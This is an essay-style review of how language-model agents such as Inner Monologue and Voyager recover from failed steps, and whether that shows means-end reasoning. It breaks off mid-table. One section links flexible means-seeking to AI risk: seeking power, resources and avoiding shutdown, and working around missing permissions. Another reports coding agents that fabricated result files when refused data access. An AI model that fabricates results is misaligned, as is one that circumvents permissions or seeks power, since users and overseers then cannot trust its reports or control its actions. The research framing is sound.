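# Replanning and self-explanation after failure in language-model agents, and whether they show flexible means-end reasoning

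## Retrying, replanning and means-end reasoning

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model, a neural network that continues whatever text it receives, to choose its next action. The text the model receives is called the prompt. Hand-written code called a scaffold puts the task and the latest results into the prompt, reads an action from the model's reply, carries it out in a game, on a robot or on a computer, and decides when to stop. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups built agents in which the model responded to a failure by writing down what had gone wrong and why, and then writing a new plan. The best-known are Inner Monologue, which ran on robots; DEPS and Voyager, which both played Minecraft; and Reflexion, which carried written lessons from one attempt at a task to the next. Newer language models have long since replaced the ones these agents used,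 so their scores are out of date. It is still disputed whether the agents were pursuing an outcome by whatever means would work or only trying again with a better prompt.

In Minecraft, players make sticks from planks and planks from logs. If an agent is told to make sticks and issues the crafting command with no planks in its inventory, the command fails. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) quote the message their game interface returns in such a case, "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". The model then rewrites its program, which is one of at least four possible responses to the failure.

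The agent could retry, which means issuing the same command again. Without planks, the command will fail every time. Retrying is right, though, when chance caused the failure, as when a gripper drops a block. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction for its robots, which retry after a random failure and replan when the step cannot work at all.

It could resample, which means asking the model for another answer with the same prompt and no information about the failure. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the new draft may happen to begin with chopping down a tree. If a verifier (the program, person or other model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) accepts it, the agent has succeeded by chance, since the failure had no influence on the new draft.

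The model could also fix the problem described in the error message. If the interface reports that two planks are missing, the model adds a line that fetches two planks. This is replanning, because the remaining steps change, but whoever programmed the interface has already supplied the diagnosis. The model needs to know little more than where planks come from.

Now suppose the interface returns only the word "failed". The agent then has to work out that crafting sticks requires two planks in the inventory, and notice that it has none. Such a requirement is a precondition, something that must already be true for a step to succeed. Getting planks becomes a subgoal, an intermediate result the plan must reach before the agent can craft sticks. If no tree is in sight, the agent may have to take the planks from an abandoned house. A verbal diagnosis is a text in which the model states why the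 attempt failed. Here the model has to produce the diagnosis itself, in writing or otherwise, before it can change the plan sensibly.

An agent can end up with sticks in its inventory through resampling, message-led repair or a real diagnosis, so a success rate does not distinguish between them.

### Fixed ends and varied means

William James drew this contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they keep pressing against it even though going round the card's edge would bring them closer. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it leads anywhere depends on accidents, whereas Romeo's end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely". James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as his criterion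 of mind.

Means-end reasoning in an agent is choosing actions because the agent expects them to bring about a given outcome, and changing them when that expectation changes. An agent that responds to a failed crafting command by looking for an abandoned house may be reasoning this way, whereas one that keeps issuing the same command shows no sign of it.

James's other example is less clear-cut than he suggested. A frog under water swims straight up for air, and if an upturned jar blocks its way, it will "restlessly explore the neighborhood" until it finds a way down and around the rim. James counted this as a fixed end with varying means. But an animal that swam at random when blocked, and stopped once it reached air, would also get out. James also reports that the physiologist Goltz saw frogs without cerebral hemispheres escape in the same way. Goltz concluded that a frog's intelligence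 does not reside in the hemispheres, but the result could equally mean that escaping the jar takes little intelligence. James himself allowed that a useful result may be the blind product of a push from behind. Reaching the same end by a new route is therefore some evidence of means-end reasoning, but how much depends on what else could have produced the route. To find out, one has to interfere with the end or the means and see what changes.

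### Two tests from animal learning

Psychologists have tested rats for goal-directed action for decades. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, define it as the integration of two kinds of information: what an action causes, and what that result is worth. The lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quote a definition by Anthony Dickinson, who developed much of this work with Bernard Balleine. He adds that the value must be the current one, and that the two kinds of information together must make the action a reasonable way of getting the goal. Psychologists test for each kind separately.

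Outcome devaluation changes how much an animal values an outcome without changing which action produces it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical experiment. An animal learns to obtain two rewards by two actions, such as pressing a lever for food pellets and pulling a chain for sucrose solution. The experimenter lets it eat its fill of one reward, then tests which action it chooses when neither produces a reward. Griffiths and colleagues explain that if rewards did arrive, the rat could learn during the test itself that an action now produces something it is tired of. Rats clearly prefer the action that used to produce the food they have not just eaten. Past rewards alone cannot explain this shift, because the rats have never experienced either action producing a reward they did not want. They must be combining what each action produces with how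 much they value that outcome now.

A habit would continue even after the outcome lost its value, and a machine's behaviour might be habitual in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to actions. If the system has stored only how much reward each action used to bring, it cannot pass the devaluation test until it has tried the action again.

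Contingency degradation works the other way round: the reward keeps its worth, and the experimenter breaks the link between action and reward. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of that link, for an action A and an outcome O:

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

Suppose a rat receives sucrose with probability 0.2 when it presses a lever and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.2. The experimenter then starts to deliver sucrose with probability 0.2 when the rat does not press as well. Pressing is followed by sucrose as often as before, but ΔP is now zero because the rat is just as likely to get sucrose without pressing. An agent that acts for the sake of the outcome should stop pressing. In the experiment by Balleine and Dickinson that Griffiths and colleagues describe, rats selectively cut back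 on the action whose reward had become free. According to its title, the obsessive-compulsive disorder study found that people's knowledge of what an action brings about can differ from what they go on doing. An agent that writes out a correct diagnosis might likewise fail to act on it.

There are also human versions, one of which can be used with language models almost unchanged. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants use a joystick to tilt a vending machine left or right and learn which outcome each direction produces. They have to answer six test questions in a row correctly. The experimenters then tell them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits, and let them tilt the machine freely without feedback.

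A devaluation test for an artificial agent might begin with the agent chopping trees to get sticks and mining stone to build a furnace. The experimenter then tells the agent in the prompt that nobody needs sticks any more, and the scaffold hides the results of the next few actions. The test is whether the agent stops chopping trees. This message must not mention trees or planks, because otherwise the agent could pass by obeying an instruction. To test contingency degradation, the experimenter would make planks start appearing in the inventory whether or not the agent chops, and check whether it keeps chopping.

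In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a contingency test, although they do not present it as one. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid to a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always suppress this association.

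This result is mixed, but on balance fairly good for the model. It left the useless key alone in 83% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, so the detours must have been few or short. Unlike in the rat experiment, the model had never been rewarded for keys on that grid, so any tendency to collect the key came from training. In another version, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. This shows a bias, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can choose means, because taking that path added no steps.

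Failing such a test can also have an innocent explanation. An agent that does not know where planks come from cannot replan, however much its behaviour is bent on sticks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent's score with the score it would reach if it made full use of the abilities it shows on the separate parts of the task:

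goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

If an agent would score 10 by playing randomly and 20 by fully using its abilities, and it actually scores 17, the value is 0.7. Most of the models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Those models are old now, but anyone who interprets an agent's failure to recover as a lack of purpose still needs to correct for ability.

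### The argument and its rival

The case for crediting recovering agents with means-end reasoning runs as follows:

1. These agents reach goals by means that nobody scripted.
2. They find those means through a diagnosis of the failure.
3. Policies trained purely by reinforcement learning could not have done so.
4. So these agents pursue outcomes flexibly.

The claim that "nobody scripted" the behavior needs some qualification. Huang and colleagues' robots could only carry out short skills from a library, each a previously trained policy, and the language model chose the next one, so only the sequence was new. A new sequence still counts for something, since Romeo also already knew how to climb. Voyager went further, because its model wrote its own programs using a set of basic commands.

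The claim about reinforcement learning is meant to show that recovery is a demanding ability, one that an older kind of system could not have managed. It is too strong as a general claim. Wang and colleagues assert only that reinforcement and imitation learning on primitive actions "could be challenging" for exploration, interpretability and generalization. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement-learning systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. The claim may still hold for policies that do no such search.

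However, the argument depends mostly on the word "through" in the second step, because a model can write a plausible account of its failure and then succeed for an unrelated reason, such as getting another attempt.

The rival reading is that a loop of attempts with a stop signal produces the same behaviour. The loop needs only some variety between attempts and a verifier that ends it when one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and four attempts, that chance is 59%. Someone who saw only the final outcome would see an agent that failed, kept trying and succeeded.

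Huang and colleagues ran something like this loop in simulated block-moving tasks. They compared Inner Monologue with CLIPort, a policy trained directly on the instructions, which acts one step at a time without diagnosing failures and has no language model to plan for it. CLIPort put all the blocks into a given bowl in 32% of episodes when it ran for a fixed number of steps, and in 94% when it repeated its step until an always-correct signal showed that the task was complete. The best version of Inner Monologue succeeded in 56%. With the signal, CLIPort also did slightly better than Inner Monologue on two of the other three tasks CLIPort had trained on.

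The same loop scored zero on all four tasks that were new to it, while Inner Monologue reached 82% and 86% on two of them. A language-model planner that received only a list of the objects on the table, with no feedback on success or failure, reached 56% and 62% on those two tasks, so a large part of the advantage came from understanding the instruction rather than from replanning. Feedback on progress added the remaining 26 and 24 points, which is a real gain, though it was measured over only 50 episodes per task.

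Persistence is not conclusive evidence of means-end reasoning either. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that collapses once it reaches a certain height, and treated willingness to start again as a natural sign of goal-directedness, but an agent that can only retry would also pass this test. They acknowledge a similar weakness in another of their measures, the number of times a model repeats a measurement, because language models can get stuck repeating the same output.

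The two readings make different predictions in some cases. If blind attempts almost never contain a working route, p is close to zero and more attempts will not help. If the outcome loses its value, a loop that runs until it receives its stop signal will keep going, whereas an agent that acts for the sake of the outcome should quit.

### Why the answer matters

Much of the worry about capable AI concerns the means it might seek. Money, computing power and not being switched off would help with almost any goal, so almost any goal-directed system would have some reason to seek them. Everitt and colleagues call such subgoals a key ingredient in many threat models, with deception and power-seeking among the results. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* examines Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument using an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who separates out what he calls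 the Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis, roughly that certain means are worth having for a wide range of ends. That thesis could be true and still not predict the behaviour of a system that never looks for means. A missing permission would stop such a system, whereas an agent that reasons flexibly about means would look for a way around it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) attributes both the benefit and the distinctive risk of such agents to their ability to find their own plans and subgoals, which lets them solve problems that their users could not have specified in advance.

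Whether training produces such systems by default is disputed. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* argues that it depends on how soon the system is rewarded. A system that must take thousands of steps in a game before it receives any reward has to learn a policy made up almost entirely of intermediate steps. A model that predicts text is scored immediately, so it has no apparent incentive to act in the world first. *Machine learning, functions and goals* similarly holds that reinforcement learning yields agents, while supervised learning, where a system learns to match given answers, does not. If these papers are right, the third step of the argument is nearly the reverse of the truth, since the training that supposedly cannot give flexible recovery is the kind that rewards finding means to an end. The language models in today's agents have mostly been trained on prediction and then with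 reinforcement learning, so an agent's recovery does not by itself show which kind of training produced it.

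## How an agent learns that a step has failed

An agent plans open-loop when it writes a whole plan and carries it out without checking the results. Suppose it plans to make sticks by chopping a tree, turning the logs into planks and the planks into sticks. If the chopping fails, the agent tries to make planks without logs, and every later step fails too. In closed-loop planning, the agent gets information about the world after each step and uses it to choose the next one. That information may be a single word, "failed", or a person's full explanation of what went wrong. How much credit the model deserves for recovering depends on which it received.

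### The loop in Inner Monologue

Huang and colleagues used frozen language models, meaning that they did not train them any further. The prompt held a few worked examples and then a person's instruction, such as a request for a drink. The system then went round a short loop:

1. The model writes the next step, choosing among the robot's skills.
2. A controller, the lower-level program or policy for that skill, carries out the step.
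3. The scaffold adds feedback to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and writes another step, or writes that it is done.

The feedback could be a yes or no on whether the last skill had succeeded (success detection), or a description of the scene that listed either the objects in view or the subgoals reached so far. In some kitchen runs, the model could also ask a person a question, and the person could answer in any way.

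The model isn't told directly whether a step failed by bad luck and should be retried, or cannot work and requires a new plan. In the kitchen, the two kinds of feedback roughly match these two causes of failure. If the robot fails to pick up the water and the water is still in view, it should probably try again. If the list of objects contains no water, it needs to choose a different drink.

However, the worked examples in the kitchen prompt already demonstrate both responses. In one, the robot fails twice to pick up water and tries a third time. In another, it has to move a drink and reaches for water. It then receives a list containing tea, grapefruit soda and chips, and picks up the soda. A model that continued these patterns would often recover correctly. It would still have to know that soda is a drink, but it would not have to work out for itself that a missing object calls for a substitute.

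### Blocks on a simulated table

The first experiment used a simulated arm with up to four blocks and three bowls. The researchers added noise to the camera image, to the controller's choice of where to grip, and, by about 2 centimetres, to where the arm put things down. The planner was a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which is small by current standards.

One version of the planner received only a list of objects at the start. Another was also told after each move whether that move had worked. A third began by listing its subgoals, and after each move a script reported which ones were currently met. The baseline for all three was CLIPort, a policy that acts without a language-model planner. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes per task. CLIPort had trained on the first four tasks, and the planner's prompt could include examples from them.

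| Task | CLIPort, fixed number of steps | CLIPort with stop signal | Planner, object list only | Planner with success feedback | Planner with progress feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 24% | 74% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all blocks | 2% | 32% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| All blocks to one corner or side | 2% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 32% | 94% | 52% | 46% | 56% |
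| Blocks in different corners | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 0% | 0% | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 0% | 0% | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Stack blocks in one corner or on one side | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Averaged over the eight tasks, the planner succeeded in 38% of episodes with the object list alone, 43% with success feedback and 51% with progress feedback. Learning only that a move had failed therefore raised the success rate by about five percentage points. Progress feedback helped more, probably because a later move can knock over a tower that the robot has already built, and a report on the latest move alone may not reveal this. But before each move, the version with progress feedback also wrote a short summary of what remained to be done, which may account for some of its advantage.

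CLIPort's results matter most for the question of means-end reasoning. It was trained to imitate 20,000 demonstrations, and it takes in a new camera image before every move. It can therefore respond to a failure without explicitly detecting one, because it treats a dropped block as a block that is not yet in the bowl. However, it cannot detect when it has finished a task. When given the stop signal, it led the best planner on three familiar tasks, but two of those leads were only 6 and 2 points. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, since each figure comes from 50 episodes and has a standard error of six or seven points. CLIPort did much better on the single bowl and the planner did clearly better on pick and place, while the other two results are best read as ties.

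On familiar tasks, a policy with no plan or diagnosis recovered about as well as one with both. However, the policy without a plan had the advantage of the stop signal, while the planner had to determine for itself when it was done.

CLIPort's scores of zero on the unfamiliar tasks do not show that it cannot recover from failure, because a policy that has never learned what "matching bowls" means fails before recovery becomes relevant. The experiment also did not test a planner that received only the stop signal, so it is unclear how much of the planner's gain on these tasks came from the content of the feedback and how much from the extra moves it prompted. CLIPort learned by imitation, so its scores are weak evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

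### A real table and a kitchen

The second experiment used a real arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm had to complete a stack of three blocks, two of which were already stacked, and to sort fruit from bottles, with ten runs of each task. An open-loop planner, which looked at the table only once, succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list of objects after every step raised this to 45%, success detection alone raised it to 40%, and the two together raised it to 90%. The rise from two successes to ten on the stacking task is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

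Only part of this was recovery from failure. The top block of the existing pair hid the one beneath it, so the open-loop planner's object list included only two blocks, and Huang and colleagues put its chance of completing the stack at 50% for that reason alone. Updating the list filled a gap that existed before any step had failed. The recovery came from success detection, which made the robot repeat moves that had missed. It is unclear how often moves missed, because Huang and colleagues give the standard deviation of the noise they added as 4 millimetres in the main text, but as 15 millimetres for stacking and 7 for sorting in the appendix. The blocks were 4 centimetres wide, so noise of 15 millimetres would cause frequent misses, while 4 millimetres would be a minor problem.

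In the third experiment, a wheeled robot in an office kitchen used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, as its planner. The baseline was SayCan, an earlier system that multiplies the language model's probability for each skill by a learned estimate of whether the skill would work from the robot's current position. SayCan gets no feedback on whether the skill worked. Over 120 evaluations, SayCan completed 30.8% of its tasks, Inner Monologue with success feedback 48.7%, and Inner Monologue with success and object feedback 60.4%.

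In some runs, people deliberately interfered to make a skill fail. SayCan's success rate then fell from 50% to 12.5% on simple manipulation, from 50% to zero on tasks that also involved moving around the kitchen, and from 83.3% to zero on tasks with drawers. With the same interference, Inner Monologue with both kinds of feedback succeeded on 33.3%, 75% and 44.4% of these tasks, respectively. SayCan's drop was nearly guaranteed because it has no explicit way to repeat a failed skill. A more informative comparison would have been with a version of SayCan that blindly repeated each failed skill once or twice.

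Some disturbances required only another try, while others required a different skill. The reported success rates combine the two, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was replanning. The individual figures are also imprecise because each rests on about seven runs (120 evaluations across three systems, three kinds of task and two conditions).

### Who noticed the failure

Scripts and people supplied much of the information about whether a step had worked. In the simulation, scripts read the success signal, the object list and the completed subgoals from the simulator's true state. In the kitchen, a trained image classifier judged success by comparing pictures from before and after each skill, but people supplied the lists of objects. The robot did without scripts and people only on the real table, where it used an object detector and simple rules about distances.

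Huang and colleagues tried two object detectors in place of the people in ten kitchen episodes, and the more accurate one missed 28% of the objects. If a detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot wastes a retry, but if it wrongly reports a success, the robot may carry on with an empty gripper. Even when the feedback was correct, the models sometimes chose skills for objects that were not there.

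The paper's most striking example of replanning also depends on help. The robot is told to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. It tries to lift the purple block, which the researchers have made too heavy, and fails. It then receives the hint "the purple block is too heavy". The model proposes to "find a lighter block" and completes the task.

The hint gave the reason the lift had failed, so the model only had to infer that a lighter block would do. That is a real step from cause to remedy, but a short one when the instruction allows any two blocks. The lighter block is better described as a new means to the same goal, because putting two blocks in the bowl remained possible throughout. Huang and colleagues instead describe the change as proposing a new goal once the old one becomes infeasible. To test the model's own diagnosis, one could report only that the lift had failed and see whether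 the model then avoided the purple block. A false hint, such as that the block was slippery, would test whether the content of the hint mattered.

In one demonstration, a person also changed the goal while the robot was working, then later told it to finish the previous task. The planner switched correctly both times. This doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues outcomes from one that simply obeys the latest instruction, since both should be able to do it.

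Huang and colleagues write that the planner did this without similar examples in its prompt. Yet the prompt they print for kitchen runs with human interaction includes examples in which one person changes their mind about throwing away a lime soda and another turns down fruit and asks for something else. Returning to an interrupted task goes beyond those examples, as does stopping when asked, which the planner did in another demonstration. The researchers add that such abilities were not consistent.

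### The same error in a different place

Many newer agents act through tool calls, in which the model writes a request to a program and the scaffold returns the program's output in a message labelled as a tool result. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the position of an error message in this conversation changes what a model does next.

In one study, researchers wrote 60 scenarios with simple lookup tools, such as flight status, and gave each scenario three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, call again with the value given in the error message after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. In the ordinary format, the error stays in the tool's message. In the alternative format, the researchers deleted the failed call and restated it and its error in a note at the end of the user's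 message.

Five of the six models in this first study acted correctly more often on temporary and fixable errors when the note replaced the tool message. With the ordinary tool message, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never repeated the call after a temporary error and corrected only 2% of fixable errors. With the note, it repeated the call after every temporary error and corrected 95% of fixable ones. But its rate of stopping after unrecoverable errors fell from 100% to 60%. So the note made the model more likely to call again, usually but not always when that was right, rather than simply helping it understand its failures.

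Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite weakness. In the ordinary format, it repeated or corrected its calls in 98% of cases but stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable errors. It never stopped when the failed exchange was deleted, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when its failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed.

If an agent chooses its next step by working out what would succeed, the position of the error message should have little effect on its behavior. It had a large effect on these models. This is evidence against using scores from a single format, whether good or bad, to judge if the models have flexible means-end reasoning. The models were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may be less sensitive to the message's position.

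Woo and colleagues also tested a sentence of guidance that indicated the right response, such as a statement that the same call would probably succeed on a second try. With both the note and the guidance, nearly every model except Llama chose correctly almost every time. The researchers point out that this measures whether models follow guidance rather than whether they can diagnose the failure.

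A second study, with 13 models, kept the failed call and put the note and guidance in a new user message after it. This scored 3.9 points higher than deleting the failed call among the smaller models and 5.3 points higher among the larger ones. Almost all of the gain came from two Llama models.

Woo and colleagues then built this format into the software that runs the models, using rules that recognized errors from their wording. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with both temporary and permanent tool faults, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. A program that was given the type of fault in advance raised success by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points, respectively, even though it left its guidance in the tool message. The software's rules supplied the right guidance for only 29.8% of the errors, so identifying the fault may matter more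 than where the message appears. On Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of longer tasks, the new format made no measurable difference.

When a failure does not register properly, an agent can go on to make up results. In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access, and no retry could change that. With the new format, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a result file with made-up contents, since it had no data, in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with the other.

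Keeping a failed call and its error in the conversation can also do harm, by making a model more likely to repeat the call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this effect in very small models. When the models always picked their most probable next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's text, which the models tended to copy. In a code-repair test, the error report made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but their tendency to copy it far outweighed this. Woo and colleagues ran a similar measurement on their larger models and found that the record of the failure made repetition less likely on average, and more likely in only about 12% of cases.

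### Restarting from a trusted position

Feedback can also tell an agent what position it has reached. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) studied this with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The model writes a short program that prints a complete list of moves, and a checker replays them until it reaches an illegal one. The checker then gives the model the last valid position (the checkpoint), a few of the moves that led there, the legal next moves and the error message, and the model writes the rest of the plan. The model can trust the checkpoint because the checker calculated it.

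To find out which information matters, Mazaheri followed a known solution for about a third of its length, inserted one wrong move and asked the model to take over. He did this 550 times for each kind of feedback. The main results were:

| What the model worked from | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Position after the wrong move | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| The same position and the error message | 20.7% | 3.1% |
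| Last valid position and the wrong move | 83.1% | 40.4% |
| Full RePoT checkpoint | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| Checkpoint information, but starting again from the beginning | 82.4% | 94.5% |
| One move at a time, which the checker accepts or rejects | 13.1% | 4.5% |

Mazaheri concludes that recovery depends on the checkpoint rather than on the error text. The gap between 20.7% and 80.7% for Gemini is large, but his abstract overstates the result by claiming that every method with checkpoint information passed 30% on GPT-5.4-mini and 70% on Gemini. He counts the move-by-move method among them, and it fell far short of those figures. The error-only condition also started from the position after the wrong move, so it differed from the checkpoint conditions in more than the information it gave.

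The scores for starting again need not reflect any use of the information about what went wrong. On Mazaheri's main set of 775 puzzles, GPT-5.4-mini solved 86.3% at the first attempt and Gemini 81.3%. If the puzzles in the two tests are about equally hard, a model that ignored the failure and solved the puzzle afresh would score not far below the 94.5% and 82.4% in the table.

On the main set, Mazaheri compared RePoT with a second attempt from scratch, allowing each method at most two calls to the model. GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well with both, reaching 96.9% with RePoT and 96.6% with the second attempt. Gemini did better with RePoT, at 87.7% against 84.1%. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning did worse with RePoT, at 61.4% against 68.0%.

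According to Mazaheri, repair helps when the first plan was mostly sound and leaves a long stretch of valid moves to build on. Among puzzles where the first attempt had failed under both methods, repair solved 17.9% of Gemini's 112 cases and a new attempt solved 3.6%. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 226 such cases, of which repair solved none and a new attempt solved 8.4%.

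## Repairing a program from error messages in Voyager

The robots in Inner Monologue chose one skill at a time. Voyager has GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in early 2023, write a whole JavaScript program, which may chop trees, craft tools and explore before anything checks the result. A separate GPT-4 prompt, the curriculum, proposes each task, such as crafting a stone shovel. A skill library stores the programs that worked and supplies the most relevant ones to later prompts. The rest happens in an inner loop, which Wang and colleagues set out as an algorithm:

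1. GPT-4 receives the task, the agent's inventory and surroundings, and some stored skills. From the second round on, it also receives its last program and the feedback on it.
2. It explains why the last program failed, writes a step-by-step plan, and then writes a new program.
3. The game runs the program. Hand-written functions post progress messages in the game's chat, and the interpreter (the software that executes the code) returns any errors.
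4. A second GPT-4 call, the critic, reads the task and the agent's state after the run. It decides whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to do.
5. If the critic accepts the result, the program goes into the library and the curriculum sets a new task. Otherwise the loop starts again. After four failed rounds, Voyager drops the task, though the curriculum may propose it again later.

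Voyager's prompt instructs GPT-4 to answer "Why does the code not complete the task?" and to say what the messages and errors imply. Because the prompt requires this diagnosis, the diagnosis doesn't show that GPT-4 would look for causes unprompted.

The critic can't easily diagnose a failure, because it sees neither the program nor the error messages. In one example in its prompt, the agent has six planks and four sticks but no pickaxe, and the critique gives the recipe for a pickaxe. This advice helps the agent finish the task but doesn't explain what was wrong with the program.

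Voyager also doesn't reset the world between rounds. If a program mines some logs and then crashes, the next program starts with those logs in the inventory. The agent keeps its inventory even when it dies. The four rounds are therefore not independent, and a program that fails in one round might succeed unchanged in the next because part of the work is already done.

### Two planks short

In the paper's example of environment feedback, a program tries to craft a stone shovel. The chat log shows that the shovel needs two more sticks and that the sticks need two more planks. The table compares the lines of the revised program with what the prompt already contained.

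| Revised program | Already in the prompt | Left for GPT-4 to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Check for two sticks | The message about sticks, and a rule to check for required items before using them | Almost nothing |
| If they are missing, check for two planks | The message about planks, and the same rule | Almost nothing |
| If those are missing, mine an acacia log | A function for mining blocks, and a list of nearby blocks | That getting planks starts with a log, and which tree to use |
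| Turn the log into planks | A comment showing how to make oak planks from oak logs | That acacia works like oak |
| Craft the sticks, then the shovel | The two messages, which imply this order | Almost nothing |

When an attempt to craft an item fails in Voyager, a hand-written function compares the inventory with every recipe for the item, picks the recipe with the fewest missing ingredients, and prints what is missing. Wang and colleagues therefore give GPT-4 too much credit when they write in their caption that it "realizes it needs 2 more planks before crafting sticks". GPT-4 only had to reason one step further back, from planks to a tree, and the prompt helped with that step too, so the example is weak evidence that the model can diagnose a failure itself.

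### An axe that does not exist

The paper's other example begins with a program that tries to craft an "acacia axe" from acacia planks and sticks. It fails with an error message that no item has that name, along with a reference to line 18 of the program. Wang and colleagues class this as an error from the interpreter, but its wording also comes from a check that a person wrote into the crafting function.

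This error message showed what was wrong but not how to fix it. GPT-4 had to know that Minecraft calls the tool a wooden axe, whatever wood it is made from. The revised program keeps the same ingredients, three acacia planks and two sticks, and changes only the item's name. GPT-4 therefore contributed more than it did with the planks, but its contribution was knowledge of the game's vocabulary.

*Lomekwi* (2026), which studies how agents discover tools, makes a similar point about Voyager in general. To obtain rotten flesh, an agent has to see a zombie, recognize that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill it. GPT-4 recognizes this easily because it learned about Minecraft in training, whereas a new player would have to discover what zombies drop.

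Whether GPT-4 found a new means to the same end also depends on the task the curriculum had set. If the task was to get an axe, it did, because it kept the goal and corrected the means. If the task was to craft an acacia axe, it instead replaced an impossible goal with a similar one it could reach, which may still be sensible.

### Why temperature 0 matters

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At 0 the model picks the most probable word each time, so the same prompt produces the same or nearly the same program. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 everywhere except in the curriculum, where they used 0.1.

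With this setting, resampling alone would hardly help, because four drafts from an unchanged prompt would be nearly identical. If GPT-4 writes a different program in the second round, the difference must come mostly from new text in the prompt. This is a good argument against the view that Voyager just resamples until a program happens to work.

When Voyager changes a program after a failure, the change doesn't show which new text in the prompt mattered. Between rounds, the prompt gains the last program, its messages and errors, and the critique. The inventory and surroundings may also have changed, and Voyager may retrieve different skills because it uses the latest feedback to search its skill library. Any of these differences could lead the model to write a different program, whether or not it had understood the failure.

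Luck can also affect the outcome, because creatures in the game move about and GPT-4 is prompted to choose its directions of exploration at random. A useful control would have been to rerun the first program unchanged, up to four times, to measure how much repetition alone achieves in a world that keeps the results of earlier attempts.

### What the critic contributes

In the main experiment, Voyager found 63 different items within 160 prompting iterations, each one round of writing code. Wang and colleagues then removed one kind of feedback at a time. Without the critic, the number of items fell by 73%. Their plot shows that full Voyager also did better than the version without progress messages and the version without execution errors. They call the critic the most important of the three, so the other two losses were presumably smaller, but they don't give figures for either. Those figures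 would be the most useful for judging repair from error messages.

The 73% drop is hard to interpret because the critic does more than give advice. It also ends the loop when a task is complete, determines which programs enter the library, and updates the curriculum on which tasks succeeded. Without it, Voyager spent four rounds on every task, even when the first program had succeeded. If this version also had 160 iterations, it could attempt at most 40 tasks. If full Voyager averaged two rounds per task, it would attempt 80. The extra rounds alone would then halve the number of tasks attempted, even if losing the advice had no effect.

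Wang and colleagues attribute the critic's importance to its role in deciding when to move on and when to try again. As they describe it, the ablation also kept the instruction that makes GPT-4 explain why its last program failed. The 73% drop is therefore mostly evidence for the value of a reliable check on success, and only weak evidence about the value of verbal diagnosis. An ablation that kept the critic's yes-or-no verdict but removed its advice could separate the two.

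The Voyager team's test on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence for the critic. They put the agents in a new world with an empty inventory and set four tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. GPT-4 split the tasks into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT, an agent program they had adapted to Minecraft. Voyager without its skill library succeeded in 11 of its 12 attempts and AutoGPT in none, and the main remaining difference between the two was the critic.

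AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete whenever its program ran without an error. But a missing ingredient normally produces only a chat message, so AutoGPT could count a failed crafting attempt as a success. It would then not attempt a repair, even if it were capable of one.

### Three runs per method

Wang and colleagues also measured how many iterations each method needed to make tools from increasingly advanced materials. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful runs out of three in brackets.

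| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
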